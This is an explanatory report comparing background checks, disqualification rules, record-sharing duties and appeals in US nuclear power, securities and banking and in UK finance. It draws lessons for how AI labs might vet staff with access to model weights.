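Dropping the psychological assessment makes sense where even a determined saboteur could do little harm. An AI lab could apply the same reasoning to people instead of sites, since an engineer who can read the model weights could do much more damage than a recruiter.

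The table sets out the federal minimum for each kind of employer. Many firms go beyond it.

| Element | Existing nuclear plants | New reactors under 73.120 | Broker-dealers | Banks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Social Security number, immigration status, photo document | Required | Personal details must match the CRD | No method set by Section 19 |
| Employment | 3 years; every employer in the last year | 7 years | 10 years listed on Form U4; firm verifies within 30 days | No fixed period |
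| Credit history | Full history | Required | Not required; Form U4 covers bankruptcies | Not required |
| References | At least 2 people the applicant did not list | Required | Firm chooses how to check reputation | Not required |
| FBI fingerprint check | Yes, through the NRC | Yes | Yes, through a channeler, unless exempt | Not required of every bank |
| Psychological assessment | Test; interview if scores or role require it | None | None | None |
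| Work before results arrive | No unescorted access | No unescorted access | Yes, for registered staff | No, until the bank rules out a Section 19 bar |

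## Deciding what an adverse record means

Once the checks are complete, the employer has to decide what a conviction, a dismissal or a run of unpaid debts implies about the applicant. Broker-dealers and banks start from lists of disqualifying events in federal law, and only a regulator can grant an exception. A nuclear plant's reviewing official has no such list for most of the file and has to judge from the whole record whether the applicant is trustworthy and reliable.

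In practice each industry uses some of the other's method. FINRA and the FDIC use judgment when deciding on exceptions, and nuclear operators apply fixed penalties for drug and alcohol violations. A bigger difference is that in finance an outside body makes the hard decisions, while in nuclear power the employer does.

### The securities list

Section 3(a)(39) of the Securities Exchange Act lists the events that cause statutory disqualification. The main ones, according to FINRA, are:

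| Event | Time limit |
|---|---|
| Any felony conviction, and certain misdemeanors | 10 years from conviction |
| Court injunction over unlawful securities or investment banking activity | None |
| Bar by the SEC, a self-regulatory body or another financial regulator | None, even if the person may reapply; suspensions count only while they run |
| Final order by a state or federal banking, insurance or securities regulator that bars the person or rests on fraud | None stated |
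| Finding of a willful breach of securities law, or of failure to supervise someone who broke it | None stated |
| Finding of certain false statements to a regulator | None stated |

The felony entry is so broad that a felony assault disqualifies someone for as long as a felony fraud does, although only the fraud is much of a guide to how the person would treat a customer's money. The misdemeanors are mostly crimes of dishonesty, such as theft, forgery and perjury.

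The ten years run from the conviction, so a person who spends eight of them in prison has about two left on release. The disqualification ends after ten years regardless of what the person did in the meantime, and nobody has to assess whether the person has changed.

### Asking FINRA for an exception

A firm that learns of a disqualifying event in a registered employee's record must amend the person's Form U4 within ten days. It can then end the person's employment or apply to FINRA to keep them. If it does neither, the firm itself becomes ineligible for FINRA membership. The same choice applies to clerks and other non-registered staff.

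A disqualified person therefore needs a firm willing to sponsor them. The application costs $5,000, plus $2,500 for a hearing if FINRA's staff recommend refusal. Firms also pay $1,000 or $1,500 a year for most disqualified people they employ, depending on the type of misconduct. A successful broker earns a firm far more than that, but a firm would have little reason to spend the money on a settlement clerk it could easily replace. FINRA makes sponsoring a clerk somewhat easier by letting its staff approve people for purely clerical work without a hearing.

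FINRA considers how serious the event was, how long ago it happened and whether the person has been in trouble since. It also looks at the proposed job and the disciplinary history of the firm and the supervisor. Almost all approvals depend on a plan of heightened supervision. A broker who sells to the public, for example, should generally have a qualified supervisor at the same site. The SEC must acknowledge an approval before it takes effect. If FINRA refuses, the firm has 30 days to appeal to the SEC.

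If the disqualifying event happens during someone's employment, they can keep working during the review, provided the firm applies promptly and the event was not a licensing sanction, such as a bar. Since June 2021 the firm has also had to supervise them under an interim plan. New applicants have to wait for the decision before they can start.

FINRA's guide to the process does not include figures on how many applications succeed. A high approval rate would be hard to interpret anyway, because firms have a reason to drop weak cases before they pay the fee, and a person no firm will sponsor is never counted.

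### Section 19 and its reform

The bar on banking jobs for people convicted of dishonesty also covers money laundering, but does not normally cover assault. It applies even to people who avoided a conviction by entering a pretrial diversion program, in which the prosecutor drops the charge if the defendant meets certain conditions.

For most of its history Section 19 had no general time limit. The FDIC exempted some minor offenses, but a person convicted of embezzlement at 25 still needed its consent to work in a bank at 55. In December 2022 Congress passed the Fair Hiring in Banking Act, which lifts the bar in several situations:

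- Seven years have passed since the offense, or five years since the person's release from prison.
- The person committed the offense at 21 or younger, and more than 30 months have passed since sentencing.
- The offense was a lesser one, such as shoplifting, fare evasion or using a fake ID, and a year has passed since the conviction.

The exemptions for older and youthful offenses do not cover some serious financial crimes, including bank fraud and embezzlement by a bank employee. For these crimes, the FDIC cannot consent for ten years unless the sentencing court allows it.

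An FDIC rule that took effect in October 2024 brought the agency's regulations into line with the act. Under the rule, the seven years run from the last date of the misconduct. Someone still subject to the bar can apply for consent without a sponsoring bank, whereas a disqualified broker must first find a firm willing to sponsor them.

The reform added more fixed dates, which removed a large group of older cases that the FDIC would otherwise have had to consider one by one. Section 19 is therefore still a list, though a shorter one. A bank may still turn down an applicant whom the law no longer bars.

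### What the reviewing official weighs

Nuclear vetting has a much wider category, "potentially disqualifying information". In the Nuclear Energy Institute guidance, it includes criticism from a former employer, criminal history, debts in collection, tax liens, signs of drug or alcohol abuse, and discrepancies between what the applicant disclosed and what investigators found. Most of this information does not automatically exclude an applicant, but the reviewing official has to evaluate it.

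The official has to ask why any discrepancy arose. An applicant who forgot a two-week job has made an innocent mistake, but one who left it out to hide a dismissal for theft has lied, which is grounds for denial in itself. A lie can therefore count against an applicant more than the event it was meant to hide. In securities law, the Exchange Act similarly penalizes willfully false or misleading statements in a registration application.

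If adverse information emerges about someone who already has access, and no other plant has reviewed and resolved it, the official must suspend access until the matter is settled. When evaluating a criminal record, the operator must document the basis for its decision.

The industry keeps additional criteria for reviewing officials in a confidential supplement. The supplement contains safeguards information, a category of security detail that the NRC restricts by law. Keeping these criteria confidential makes it harder for a would-be saboteur to prepare a suitable history. It also prevents an honest applicant who learns why a plant denied them access from seeing the full standard that the official applied, and outside researchers from checking whether two plants apply it alike.

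The official has much less freedom over drugs and alcohol, for which the guidance sets minimum penalties:

| Violation | Minimum loss of access |
|---|---|
| First confirmed positive test | 14 days |
| Resigning or withdrawing an application before the penalty for a first positive test | 5 years |
| Using, selling or possessing illegal drugs, or drinking, in the protected area or on duty | 5 years |
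| Tampering with a test or refusing to give a specimen | Permanent |

The penalty for resigning early is harsher than the 14 days, and presumably deters workers from leaving before the result reaches their record. Before a worker can return after a first positive test, a qualified professional must find them fit for duty. The operator then tests them without warning at least 15 times over three years. Drug penalties are easier to fix in advance than penalties for theft or debt, because a confirmed test result needs less interpretation than a court file or a credit report.

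### Challenging a denial

When an operator denies or revokes a person's access, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires it to explain why, accept further information from the person, and provide an impartial internal review. On written request, the operator must also hand over the information behind the decision. It can remove the names of sources, so a worker may read that a former colleague called them dishonest without learning which one.

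Under the industry guidance, the reviewer must be a manager at least as senior as the person who made the decision and cannot belong to the access or drug-testing staff. The reviewer still works for the same company. If the reviewer sides with the worker, the operator must correct its records, which other plants can see.

Workers have no access during the review, so they can lose the job and then win the appeal. In a case reported by Justia, a legal website, the plant operator Exelon ended a worker's employment on March 1, 2005, after refusing him access. He learned that an internal reviewer had upheld the refusal on April 15, more than six weeks later. A broker can often keep working under supervision if their firm promptly applies to keep them, but a nuclear plant cannot rely on a supervisor to undo the damage a suspect reactor operator might cause.

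The 2014 guidance adds another review for people who had access and lost it. A panel of three, with one member representing the operator, one representing the worker and one independent, decides by majority vote. The operator must accept the result unless it would break NRC rules. The worker pays half the cost and cannot cross-examine witnesses. People who lost access over drug, alcohol or medical issues, or because of a felony conviction, cannot use the panel. Under the guidance, no third party may overturn the decision after the panel's review.

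Unions had already won a court ruling to the contrary. From 1991 to 2009, the NRC accepted that labor arbitrators could review denials of access at unionized plants, according to Justia's *Exelon Generation Co., LLC v. Local 15, Int'l Bhd of Elec. Workers* (2012). Exelon argued that new wording in the 2009 access rule ended arbitration, and a district court agreed. The federal appeals court in Chicago reversed, because it did not believe that the NRC would abandon a long-standing and controversial policy without clearly saying so. Wisconsin Law Journal's *Labor — nuclear power plants — security clearance* (2012) reports that arbitrators can therefore order an operator to restore unescorted access after a wrongful denial.

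The two employees in that case had lost their jobs and their access for lying about drinking or drug use. Judge Posner (2012), in *Exelon Generation Company, LLC v. Local 15, International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers*, accepted the ruling as legally sound but found the result "disturbing". He argued that arbitrators tend to give each side a partial victory because they need both sides to keep hiring them. In labor cases, that often means the worker returns without back pay and with a final warning. Such a compromise may suit a dispute about lateness, but it makes little sense for deciding whether someone can be alone near a reactor.

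Posner also thought workers had too little protection. A wrongful denial could shut someone out of their chosen line of work, and he believed employers at plants without a union had "carte blanche" to revoke access. He wanted the NRC or Congress to create a government review that both employers and workers could use. As a simpler alternative, he suggested that an arbitrator should be able to restore access only after finding the employee right in every respect.

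The Nuclear Regulatory Commission considered the opposite reform, a rule that would have left the final word with operators. Unions objected. In April 2016, a local with 230 members at the Oyster Creek plant in New Jersey wrote to the agency that Exelon's procedures for denying access were unfair. In August 2019 the commissioners voted 3–1 to drop the proposal, which left the appeals court's ruling in place.

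Even after that decision, an operator that reinstates someone on an arbitrator's order could still face enforcement, according to *NRC Ends Rulemaking on Third-Party Reviews of Access Authorization Fitness-for-Duty Determinations* (2019), by the law firm Morgan Lewis. An arbitrator had earlier ordered Exelon to remove disqualifying information about a worker from the industry's shared database, and the NRC then cited the removal as a violation, though without a formal penalty.

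### One applicant, three employers

Suppose a man applies to be a network administrator at a broker-dealer, a bank and a nuclear plant. Seven years ago a court convicted him of felony theft for taking copper cable from his employer, and sentenced him to probation. Over the past year he has run up $14,000 in debts, which are now in collection. He tells all three employers about the conviction and the debts.

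The broker-dealer cannot hire him for another three years without FINRA's approval. His debts make no difference because unpaid bills are not on the list. The firm could pay the fee and draw up a supervision plan, but it will probably choose another applicant. After three years it could hire him without asking anyone, even if he owed $50,000 by then.

The bank is free to employ him. The theft came before his conviction, so it is at least seven years old and Section 19 no longer applies. Before the 2022 act he would probably have needed the FDIC's consent. He could work for the bank but not the broker-dealer, even if both belong to the same group.

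The plant's reviewing official has more to do. The FBI record shows the conviction, but the employment check will not go back far enough to cover the employer he stole from, so the official may need the court file. The debts alone would typically not disqualify him. Together with the theft, they might suggest that he steals when he is short of money, or that someone could bribe him. The official could also learn that the debts came from a hospital stay and that his recent employers would gladly rehire him. Because he is a network administrator, he must also have a clinical interview.

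One official might grant the same applicant access that another would refuse, and both could defend their decisions under the guidance. Every other plant would be able to see a refusal. An AI lab in California could not simply adopt either approach, because the state's fair-hiring law restricts how employers use convictions.

Now suppose the employer fired him for the theft but never called the police. Neither finance list would apply, since there would be no conviction. The nuclear official could weigh the dismissal, provided the investigators heard of it.

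### Whom each method wrongly excludes

Lists have practical advantages. Two firms that apply the same list to the same record should reach the same result, and a clerk can do most of the work. A manager who wants to hire a star trader cannot ignore a fraud conviction. A regulator can also check the decision years later, as FINRA did at J.P. Morgan and Citigroup.

A list's weakness is that it treats very different people alike. It excludes a person convicted of a felony at 19 who has led an honest life since, but admits a thief whose employers preferred a quiet resignation. Some firms presumably use more judgment in hiring than the law requires, but they cannot hire someone the list excludes without going to the regulator.

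Judgment can deal with both of those people more sensibly, but it makes the outcome depend on one official, who works for a company that needs staff and applies criteria that are partly hidden. That official could be too lenient under pressure, or too strict for fear of blame, because admitting the wrong person may cause a scandal and wrongly refusing someone seldom does.

The best evidence of wrongful exclusion comes from the International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers, the union in the Exelon case. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Access Authorization and Fitness-for-Duty Determinations* (2019), the notice that ended the rulemaking, reports the union's figures. Over 32 years, 371 members lost their access and therefore their jobs. Of these, 46 went to arbitration and 14 eventually returned to work.

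About 30 percent of those who went to arbitration got back in. That is a high rate if each was wrongly excluded, but some may have benefited from the kind of compromise Posner described. The 325 who did not go to arbitration are harder to judge. Many may have known they would lose, while others may have found another job or lacked the union's support. If all 371 had gone to arbitration and won at the same rate, about 113 would have returned. But people with strong cases are more likely to seek arbitration, so the true number of mistakes is probably lower.

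The NRC also reported that none of the 14 reinstatements had harmed public safety or security. That was one reason it saw no need for a rule, and the estimated net cost of $4.5 million was another. Fourteen cases are too few to show that arbitrators reinstate the right people. Even if one in ten such workers caused an incident, there would be a 23 percent chance of seeing none among 14. The agency relied more on other plant protections, such as physical security and continued observation, which limit the harm one mistaken reinstatement can do.

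There is even less evidence about the lists. FINRA reported no thefts by the seven disqualified people at J.P. Morgan and Citigroup. This is only weak evidence that the list excludes some people who would do no harm, because FINRA was investigating the firms' screening, not those employees' conduct.

The NRC acknowledged that the union's figures are incomplete, because only some local unions supplied data. The figures also cover only people who lost access they already had, not applicants whom a plant refused at the outset. Those applicants have fewer ways to challenge a mistake, because the 2014 guidance reserves its three-person panel for people who once held access.

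## Reporting terminations and sharing records between employers

A person turned away by one nuclear plant can apply to another, and a broker fired for taking customers' money can look for work at another brokerage. Whether the next employer finds out depends on what the last one tells it. Many American employers confirm only a former employee's job title and dates of work. A candid reference could get the old employer sued, and it benefits only the new employer, which is often a competitor.

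Regulators have tried to change that calculation in different ways. Nuclear operators and broker-dealers must share adverse information. American banks may share their suspicions with one another but don't have to. British financial firms must give one another staff references on a standard form.

### What one plant must tell the others

Under the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's access rule, every applicant signs a release that covers the sharing of records between operators. Refusing to sign that part is sufficient cause to deny access. Once an operator has the signed release, any other operator that has denied the person access, or ended it on unfavorable terms, must supply the information requested about that decision. An ordinary past employer, by contrast, can decline to answer questions.

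Much of this information passes through the Personnel Access Data System (PADS), a database that the Nuclear Energy Institute runs. According to Courthouse News, it includes workers' criminal histories, psychological evaluations and drug-testing information.

If an operator learns something that could count against a person's trustworthiness, it must tell the reviewing official at every other plant where that person has access. It must do so the same day, without waiting for a request. For example, if a contract electrician has access at plants in Illinois and Georgia, and the Illinois operator learns on a Tuesday that police have charged him with arson, it must tell the Georgia plant's reviewing official that Tuesday. If the usual channel is down, the operator must send the information manually as soon as it reasonably can.

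The Georgia official must evaluate the news but does not have to reach the same decision as Illinois. Plants where the electrician has no access don't get a call, but they would find the information in the shared record if he applied to them.

A person denied access at one plant can't enter another, even under escort, until that plant has completed its full vetting. Its reviewing official can then decide in the person's favor, so a denial isn't a lifetime ban from the industry.

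The rule is also meant to keep harmless events from looking like denials. An operator sometimes has to suspend access because its own paperwork is late, such as a five-year criminal history update. It must record this "administrative withdrawal" where other operators can see it, but may not describe it as a denial when another plant asks. Once the late check comes back clean, the operator must immediately remove anything that links the person to the withdrawal. Applicants generally don't have to disclose an administrative withdrawal unless it is still in force or led to a denial.

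Operators must keep the records behind a denial for at least five years or until any related legal proceedings end, whichever is later. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's June 2026 proposal would cut the five-year minimum to three years to save money, but would not change the sharing duties. Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) gave January 11, 2027 as the expected publication date of the final rule.

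Under industry guidance, plants ask applicants about denials going back up to five years. With the shorter retention period, an applicant might admit to a denial from four years ago after the plant that issued it had lawfully destroyed the file. The rule separately requires operators to retain the data they share, with no stated time limit, so a later plant would probably still see that the denial happened. But it might have to rely on the applicant to explain why.

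### Who controls the database

Operators are legally required to share adverse records, but the access rule does not mention PADS, and their right to use it depends on a contract with the Nuclear Energy Institute. In 2018 that arrangement broke down over a matter unrelated to security.

NextEra Energy, which then operated eight reactors, left the institute after the institute backed a federal proposal to support struggling nuclear and coal plants. The proposal would have hurt NextEra's many gas-fired and renewable plants. According to Utility Dive, the institute then blocked the company from PADS unless it paid close to $900,000.

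NextEra's plants sued the Nuclear Energy Institute on February 2. Legal Newsline's *Energy companies Nuclear Energy Institute Inc. breached agreement regarding database access* reported their claim that they had already paid annual fees under an agreement to ensure access to the database. NextEra's St. Lucie plant in Florida was due to shut down for maintenance on February 7, and the company's utility, Florida Power & Light, said it could not efficiently screen the extra workers without the database. The utility also accused the institute of retaliating against its parent company for leaving.

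Both sides asked the judge to rule without a trial, according to E&E News' *Once allies, NEI and utility gird for trial*. In September 2018 the judge sided with the institute. Bolado (2018), in *Nuclear Trade Group Gets Quick Win In Database Access Suit*, reported that the judge found the institute had a contractual right to cut off a company that had left the group.

The access rule still applied to NextEra after the ruling. An operator without PADS has to answer other plants' requests and pass on adverse news the same day, presumably by contacting their access offices directly. That is slower, and someone has to know which plants to call. The plants still in PADS might also no longer see that operator's entries there.

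A shared database becomes more useful as more employers contribute to it. If a trade association controls it, the association gains power over its members that has little to do with security. A regulator could avoid this by running the database itself or by requiring its owner to give every operator access at cost. In its June 2026 draft guidance, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission instead continues to endorse the industry's own standards, including those on required information sharing.

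### Form U5, the CRD and BrokerCheck

In the securities industry, FINRA runs the shared database, the Central Registration Depository (CRD), so a broker-dealer cannot lose access over a dispute with a trade group. FINRA's by-laws require a firm to file Form U5 in the CRD within 30 days after a registered person leaves and to send that person a copy.

The form offers five reasons for leaving: voluntary resignation, permission to resign, discharge, death and "other". The firm must explain a discharge or a permitted resignation. It must also disclose customer complaints, criminal charges, regulatory actions, and any internal review for fraud, theft or breach of investment rules that was open when the person left.

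One question on the form requires the firm to disclose whether the person left after being accused of fraud, wrongful taking of property or violating investment rules. The firm must answer yes even if the person resigned before anyone proved the accusation, so a dishonest broker can't keep an allegation off the form just by resigning. The firm may still be tempted to pretend that nobody made one.

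The form can also arrive too late to help. A broker can resign on Friday and apply through a new firm on Monday, but the old firm has 30 days to explain the departure. Until it does, the new firm may have only the broker's account.

Customers can see part of the same record for free on BrokerCheck, FINRA's public website. It shows where a broker has worked and most customer disputes, regulatory actions and departures that followed allegations. It leaves out some information that firms and regulators can see, such as internal reviews. A former broker's record generally stays up for ten years, and longer for some serious events.

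A firm files Form U5 to end a registration, so it does not file one for a clerk or systems engineer who was never registered. At Barclays, this would have left out more than four-fifths of the people whom FINRA counted in 2023. Some of the staff best placed to copy customer data can change jobs without any report on why they left.

### Optional references at banks, compulsory ones in Britain

Under 12 U.S.C. 1828(w), which Congress added in the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001, when one insured American bank requests a written reference from another, the reference may include information about the job candidate's possible involvement in unlawful activity. The law protects the disclosing bank from liability unless it acts with malicious intent.

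Under the same act, a bank may put the facts from a suspicious activity report into a reference or a Form U5, but it may not reveal that it filed the report. Banks must use these reports to tell the Treasury about suspected crimes, and they must keep them secret.

Section 1828(w) does not require a bank to use this permission, and the bank has little reason to, because it would be helping a competitor and risking a claim of malice from the former employee. The protection covers only references between insured banks, so a bank that warned a hedge fund or an AI lab would have to rely on ordinary state law.

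British regulators require financial firms to give references rather than leaving the decision to the employer. In 2015 the Fair and Effective Markets Review, an official inquiry that followed the rigging of interest-rate and currency benchmarks, recommended compulsory references to stop people with poor conduct records from moving from firm to firm. The rules took effect for banks and insurers in March 2017 and for most other authorized financial firms in December 2019.

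The rules cover senior managers and people in "certification" roles, whose work could significantly harm the firm or its customers. Before appointing one, a firm must take reasonable steps to get references covering the past six years. Other regulated firms must reply on a standard template, disclosing any breach of the regulators' conduct rules that led to disciplinary action and any finding that the person was not fit and proper for the job. They must also disclose serious misconduct, however long ago it happened, and anything else they reasonably consider relevant.

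The British rules also cover two situations that American banking law leaves open. A firm may not sign an agreement that limits what it can disclose, so it cannot promise to leave misconduct out of a reference in exchange for a resignation. And if it discovers something within six years of the person's departure that would have changed the reference, it must tell the current employer, provided that employer is also regulated.

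| | US nuclear plants | US broker-dealers | US banks | UK financial firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to share | Yes | Yes, for registered staff | No, but the law protects banks that do | Yes, for senior and certification roles |
| When | Same day for adverse news, to plants where the person has access | Within 30 days of departure | On request | On request, as soon as reasonably practicable |
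| Who can see it | Other operators and the NRC | Firms and regulators; the public sees part | The bank that asked | The firm that asked |
| Discoveries after the person leaves | Correct the shared record; same-day notice to plants where the person has access | Amend Form U5 within 30 days | No duty | Update the reference for six years |

### Employers who read the record and hire anyway

The securities records are public enough for researchers to follow people from job to job. Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru did this for US financial advisers from 2005 to 2015 in *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (2019). They counted events such as customer complaints that ended in a settlement or award, regulatory sanctions, and dismissals after allegations. About 7 percent of advisers had at least one such event on record, and at some of the largest firms more than 15 percent did.

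Firms do punish misconduct. About 48 percent of advisers who committed misconduct left their firm within a year, compared with 19 percent of other advisers. But about 44 percent of those who left joined another firm within a year, compared with 52 percent of advisers who left without misconduct.

Out of 100 advisers with new misconduct, 52 kept their jobs and about 21 found another job in the industry, so nearly three-quarters were still advising a year later.

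The hiring firms could look up the events on BrokerCheck, and they already tended to employ more people with misconduct records. Egan and colleagues suggest that some firms specialize in unsophisticated customers, which fits their finding that misconduct was more common in counties with many elderly people and low levels of education.

Sharing records may not keep dishonest people out, because it only informs the next employer. In finance, that employer may profit from a dishonest adviser's sales while the customers bear the losses. A nuclear operator has a stronger reason to act on a warning, since sabotage would wreck its own plant and an NRC inspector can ask why it admitted someone whom another plant had refused. An AI lab that hires a rival's engineer might be somewhere in between, because it would not want its own model weights stolen but might not mind that the engineer had been careless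 with the rival's.

Some advisers leave their record behind by moving to a different regulator. Colleen Honigsberg, Edwin Hu and Robert Jackson examined this in *Regulatory Arbitrage and the Persistence of Financial Misconduct* (2022). For example, a person who gives up registration as a broker can often keep selling insurance under a state insurance commissioner, who need not apply FINRA's standards even though the customers might be the same people. Some of those who moved had committed serious misconduct.

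Nuclear power has less of this problem because one agency licenses every commercial reactor. But the access rule does not require a nuclear plant to warn a chemical plant or an airport about someone it dismissed.

### False and negotiated records

Brokers can also have entries removed from the CRD. An arbitrator can recommend expunging a customer's complaint if it was false, clearly mistaken or about someone else, and a court must then confirm the award. Honigsberg and Matthew Jacob studied more than 6,000 such requests in *Deleting Misconduct* (2021) and found that about 70 percent succeeded.

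Brokers who won expungement were more than three times as likely as the average broker to engage in new misconduct. If the process had removed only false complaints, they should have behaved about as well afterwards as everyone else. The comparison does not prove any particular complaint was true, and some brokers may attract complaints because of what they sell or to whom. But the deleted entries, taken together, would have been useful to the next employer.

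One likely reason is that these hearings were often one-sided. The customer had usually settled and no longer took part, and the firm had little reason to oppose its own broker. FINRA tightened the procedure in October 2023. When a broker brings a request separately from the customer's case, a panel of three specially trained arbitrators must now decide it unanimously. Brokers also face deadlines, and state regulators can take part.

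The opposite error is a damaging report about someone who did nothing wrong. The best-known complaints are about Wells Fargo, which by September 2016 had dismissed about 5,300 people over accounts that staff had opened without customers' permission. Some former employees told NPR that October that they had resisted or reported the practice, and that the bank had then put damaging statements on their Forms U5. The following month, three senators asked Wells Fargo whether it had used the forms to retaliate.

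Individual accounts like these are hard to verify, since a bank would describe the same dismissal as discipline. But the government found retaliation in at least some firings. In April 2017 the Labor Department ordered Wells Fargo to reinstate a manager and pay him about $5.4 million. He had lost his job in 2010 after reporting suspected fraud to his superiors and the ethics hotline, and had been unable to find banking work since. The order concerned his dismissal rather than the form.

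A firm may also exaggerate for commercial reasons. Customers often follow a broker who leaves for a competitor, and a negative entry on the broker's Form U5 gives them a reason to stay with the firm.

Courts disagree about how far to protect employers that file such reports. In *Rosenberg v. MetLife* (2007), a Form U5 stated that a dismissed employee appeared to have violated company policy on speculative insurance sales and might have been an accessory to money laundering. New York's highest court held that statements on the form have absolute privilege, so the employee cannot win a defamation suit over them even by proving malice. Many other states grant only a qualified privilege, which a firm loses if it knowingly lies or acts out of spite.

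English law gives the employee more protection. *Spring v Guardian Assurance* (1994) concerned a reference that described a former insurance salesman as a man of little or no integrity. The industry's rules at the time required his old company to provide one. The House of Lords held that an employer must take reasonable care over a reference and can owe damages for an honest but careless one. Guidance on the current British rules expects firms to let people comment on allegations, though they have no right to approve the wording. The English approach looks like the better model for a shared database, because absolute privilege removes the author's main reason to check the facts.

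The threat of a lawsuit can also make termination reports vague. A broker who leaves under suspicion can threaten arbitration, and the firm can avoid a dispute by describing the matter as a "violation of firm policy". The next employer then can't tell whether the broker forgot a signature or forged one. FINRA requires a complete and accurate account, but when the firm and the broker are both content with a vague one, neither is likely to complain.

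Nuclear operators have less room to bargain. Exelon was cited for deleting an entry from the shared database even though it was following an arbitrator's order.

### People with nothing on file

A shared record contains only what some employer noticed and wrote down. Figures from Egan and colleagues give a rough idea of how much that leaves out. They found that advisers with a misconduct record were five times as likely as the average adviser to engage in new misconduct. If those advisers are 7 percent of the workforce, they account for about 35 percent of new misconduct (0.07 × 5), and advisers with clean records account for the other 65 percent.

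So even if every firm had refused to employ anyone with a record, roughly two-thirds of the misconduct would have remained. The estimate is crude because it treats the 7 percent as constant and omits undiscovered misconduct. People with clean records would probably commit a larger share of model weight thefts, because a thief needs to copy a model only once, whereas a dishonest adviser harms customers one after another and leaves a trail of complaints.

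Sharing records can even help a person whose misconduct an earlier investigation missed. The access rule lets operators rely on information that other operators have gathered, which saves a great deal of time when a plant needs hundreds of temporary workers at once. An operator must make sure that the other operator's program met the rule's standards. But investigators can follow every step and still miss a dismissal for theft, and the next plant may then accept their clean result without investigating again.

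The duty to report later discoveries is more useful against this kind of insider. Suppose an engineer leaves in March, and in June the old employer finds from its access logs that he copied confidential files in his last week. A British bank would have to tell his new employer if that firm was regulated and the rules covered his old role. A broker-dealer would have to amend his Form U5 if he had been registered, and a nuclear operator would have to notify any plant where he now had access. An American AI lab has no equivalent duty, and employment, privacy and antitrust law would affect what it could tell a rival.

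All of these duties begin when the former employer finds something. An employer that stops examining people's account activity on the day they leave will rarely have anything to report.

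## Clearing temporary workers for a refueling outage

Every 18 to 24 months, the operator of a nuclear reactor shuts it down to replace part of the fuel. During this refueling outage, which typically lasts about a month, workers also do repairs and inspections that they cannot do safely while the reactor is running. The operator's own staff cannot finish the work in that time, so the operator brings in several hundred contractors, and at some plants more than a thousand. They include welders, pipefitters, electricians and scaffold builders, and most leave when the reactor restarts.

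If a 1,000-megawatt reactor would otherwise sell its power at $40 a megawatt-hour, its owner loses $960,000 in sales for every day of the outage (1,000 × 24 × $40) and still has to pay the contractors. Electricity prices vary widely, but even if vetting cost $1,000 a person, which is only a guess, clearing 1,000 people would cost only about as much as one extra day of shutdown. Operators therefore have a much stronger reason to make vetting quick than to make it cheap.

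### Shorter checks for people who left recently

Many outage workers travel from plant to plant, so another operator has often vetted them within the past few months. Under the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's access rule, an operator can skip some checks if a worker's last access ended on good terms, and how many it can skip depends on how long ago that access ended. The table combines the rule with the detailed steps in the Nuclear Energy Institute's 2014 guidance.

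| Time since last access | Before the worker enters | After the worker enters |
|---|---|---|
| None (current access at another plant) | Consent and identity | Nothing further |
| 30 days or less | Consent, personal history and identity; drug and alcohol tests for a few | Drug result, if tested, within 5 business days |
| 31 to 365 days | Consent, personal history and identity; negative alcohol test; drug specimen | Employment check within 5 business days, or 10 with an extension; drug result within 5 |
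| More than 1 year, less than 3 | All the initial checks, but the employment check goes back only to the last access | Nothing further |
| 3 years or more, never, or last access ended badly | All the initial checks | Nothing further |

Everyone also needs up-to-date training in behavioral observation. In the rule, an "update" is for a worker returning after 31 to 365 days, and a "reinstatement" is for one returning after one to three years. The industry guidance swaps the two terms, so a manager who reads both documents has to go by the number of days.

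Every check must usually be finished before a worker gets access, but for people returning after 31 to 365 days, investigators have five business days after access is granted to finish the employment check. The operator can allow another five business days if the delay is outside its control and it knows of nothing in the past five years that might disqualify the worker. If the check is still unfinished after that, the operator must withdraw access until it is done.

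The operator doesn't have to call any employers about workers who have been away for 30 days or less. Workers away for up to five days also skip the drug test. For those away 6 to 30 days, the operator picks some at random for testing, using at least its normal random testing rate for a 30-day period. The rules currently require the number of random tests each year to equal at least half the workforce, so at that minimum about 4 percent of these workers would have to give a specimen (50 percent × 30/365).

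The operator counts the time since a worker's last access ended up to the day he applies, not the day work starts. Suppose a pipefitter's access ended on October 20, 2025. If he applies on October 15, 2026, he has been away for less than a year and can start before investigators have spoken to his recent employers. If he applies on October 25, he needs new references and a new credit check, FBI search and psychological assessment before he can enter. Operators schedule most outages for spring and fall, when demand for power is low, so someone who works only in the fall will often be close to the one-year limit.

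The tiers favor workers who travel. A welder who works only at her local plant, which refuels every 18 months, will have been away for about 17 months each time and must repeat nearly all the checks. One who follows the outages around the country may never be away for more than a few weeks. That makes sense for security, since other operators have been observing and testing the traveling welder in the meantime, but the workers with access to the most plants therefore undergo the fewest new checks at each one.

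### The end of temporary clearance

Before the security orders that followed September 11, 2001, operators could admit unvetted workers faster by giving them a temporary clearance and finishing the investigation later. Some of the old wording remains in NMC's *Access Authorization Program* (2004), a procedure of the Nuclear Management Company, which ran several reactors in the Midwest. When someone with a temporary clearance worked in a vital area, a person with a full clearance had to provide "oversight". This meant contact frequent and regular enough to ensure the worker was not doing anything unauthorized, which is looser than an escort.

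The orders ended this arrangement. NMC made its change on April 7, 2003, three months after the order on access authorization. From then on, anyone who had not held access in the previous three years had to go through the full initial process.

Temporary clearance was weak because it allowed late checks for the people operators knew least about. A group planning sabotage could have sent a recruit with no history in the industry to a plant during an outage, when hundreds of unfamiliar workers are normal. The rules now allow late checks only for people who have passed a full investigation and left on good terms within the past year.

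Operators need reliable records to know who their temporary workers are. By July 7, 2003, NMC had to enter data in the industry's shared database for everyone who had held access authorization since January. The data included the dates of each person's psychological evaluation, criminal record check, latest drug test and background investigation, and the name of the company that held the papers. NMC also had to list everyone it had denied access since January 1, 1997. An access clerk at another plant could then see which checks were still current without asking each previous plant for its file.

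That information now goes through PADS, which probably saves the most time during an outage, when the operator must work out hundreds of people's access histories within a few weeks.

### Relying on contractors' investigations

An operator can accept all or part of a vetting program that a contractor runs if the program meets the federal standard, but the operator must still decide whether to grant access. Day & Zimmermann, which also supplies maintenance workers to nuclear plants, sells screening as a service and claims to carry out more than 10,000 investigations a year for 10 nuclear utilities and more than 250 industry vendors.

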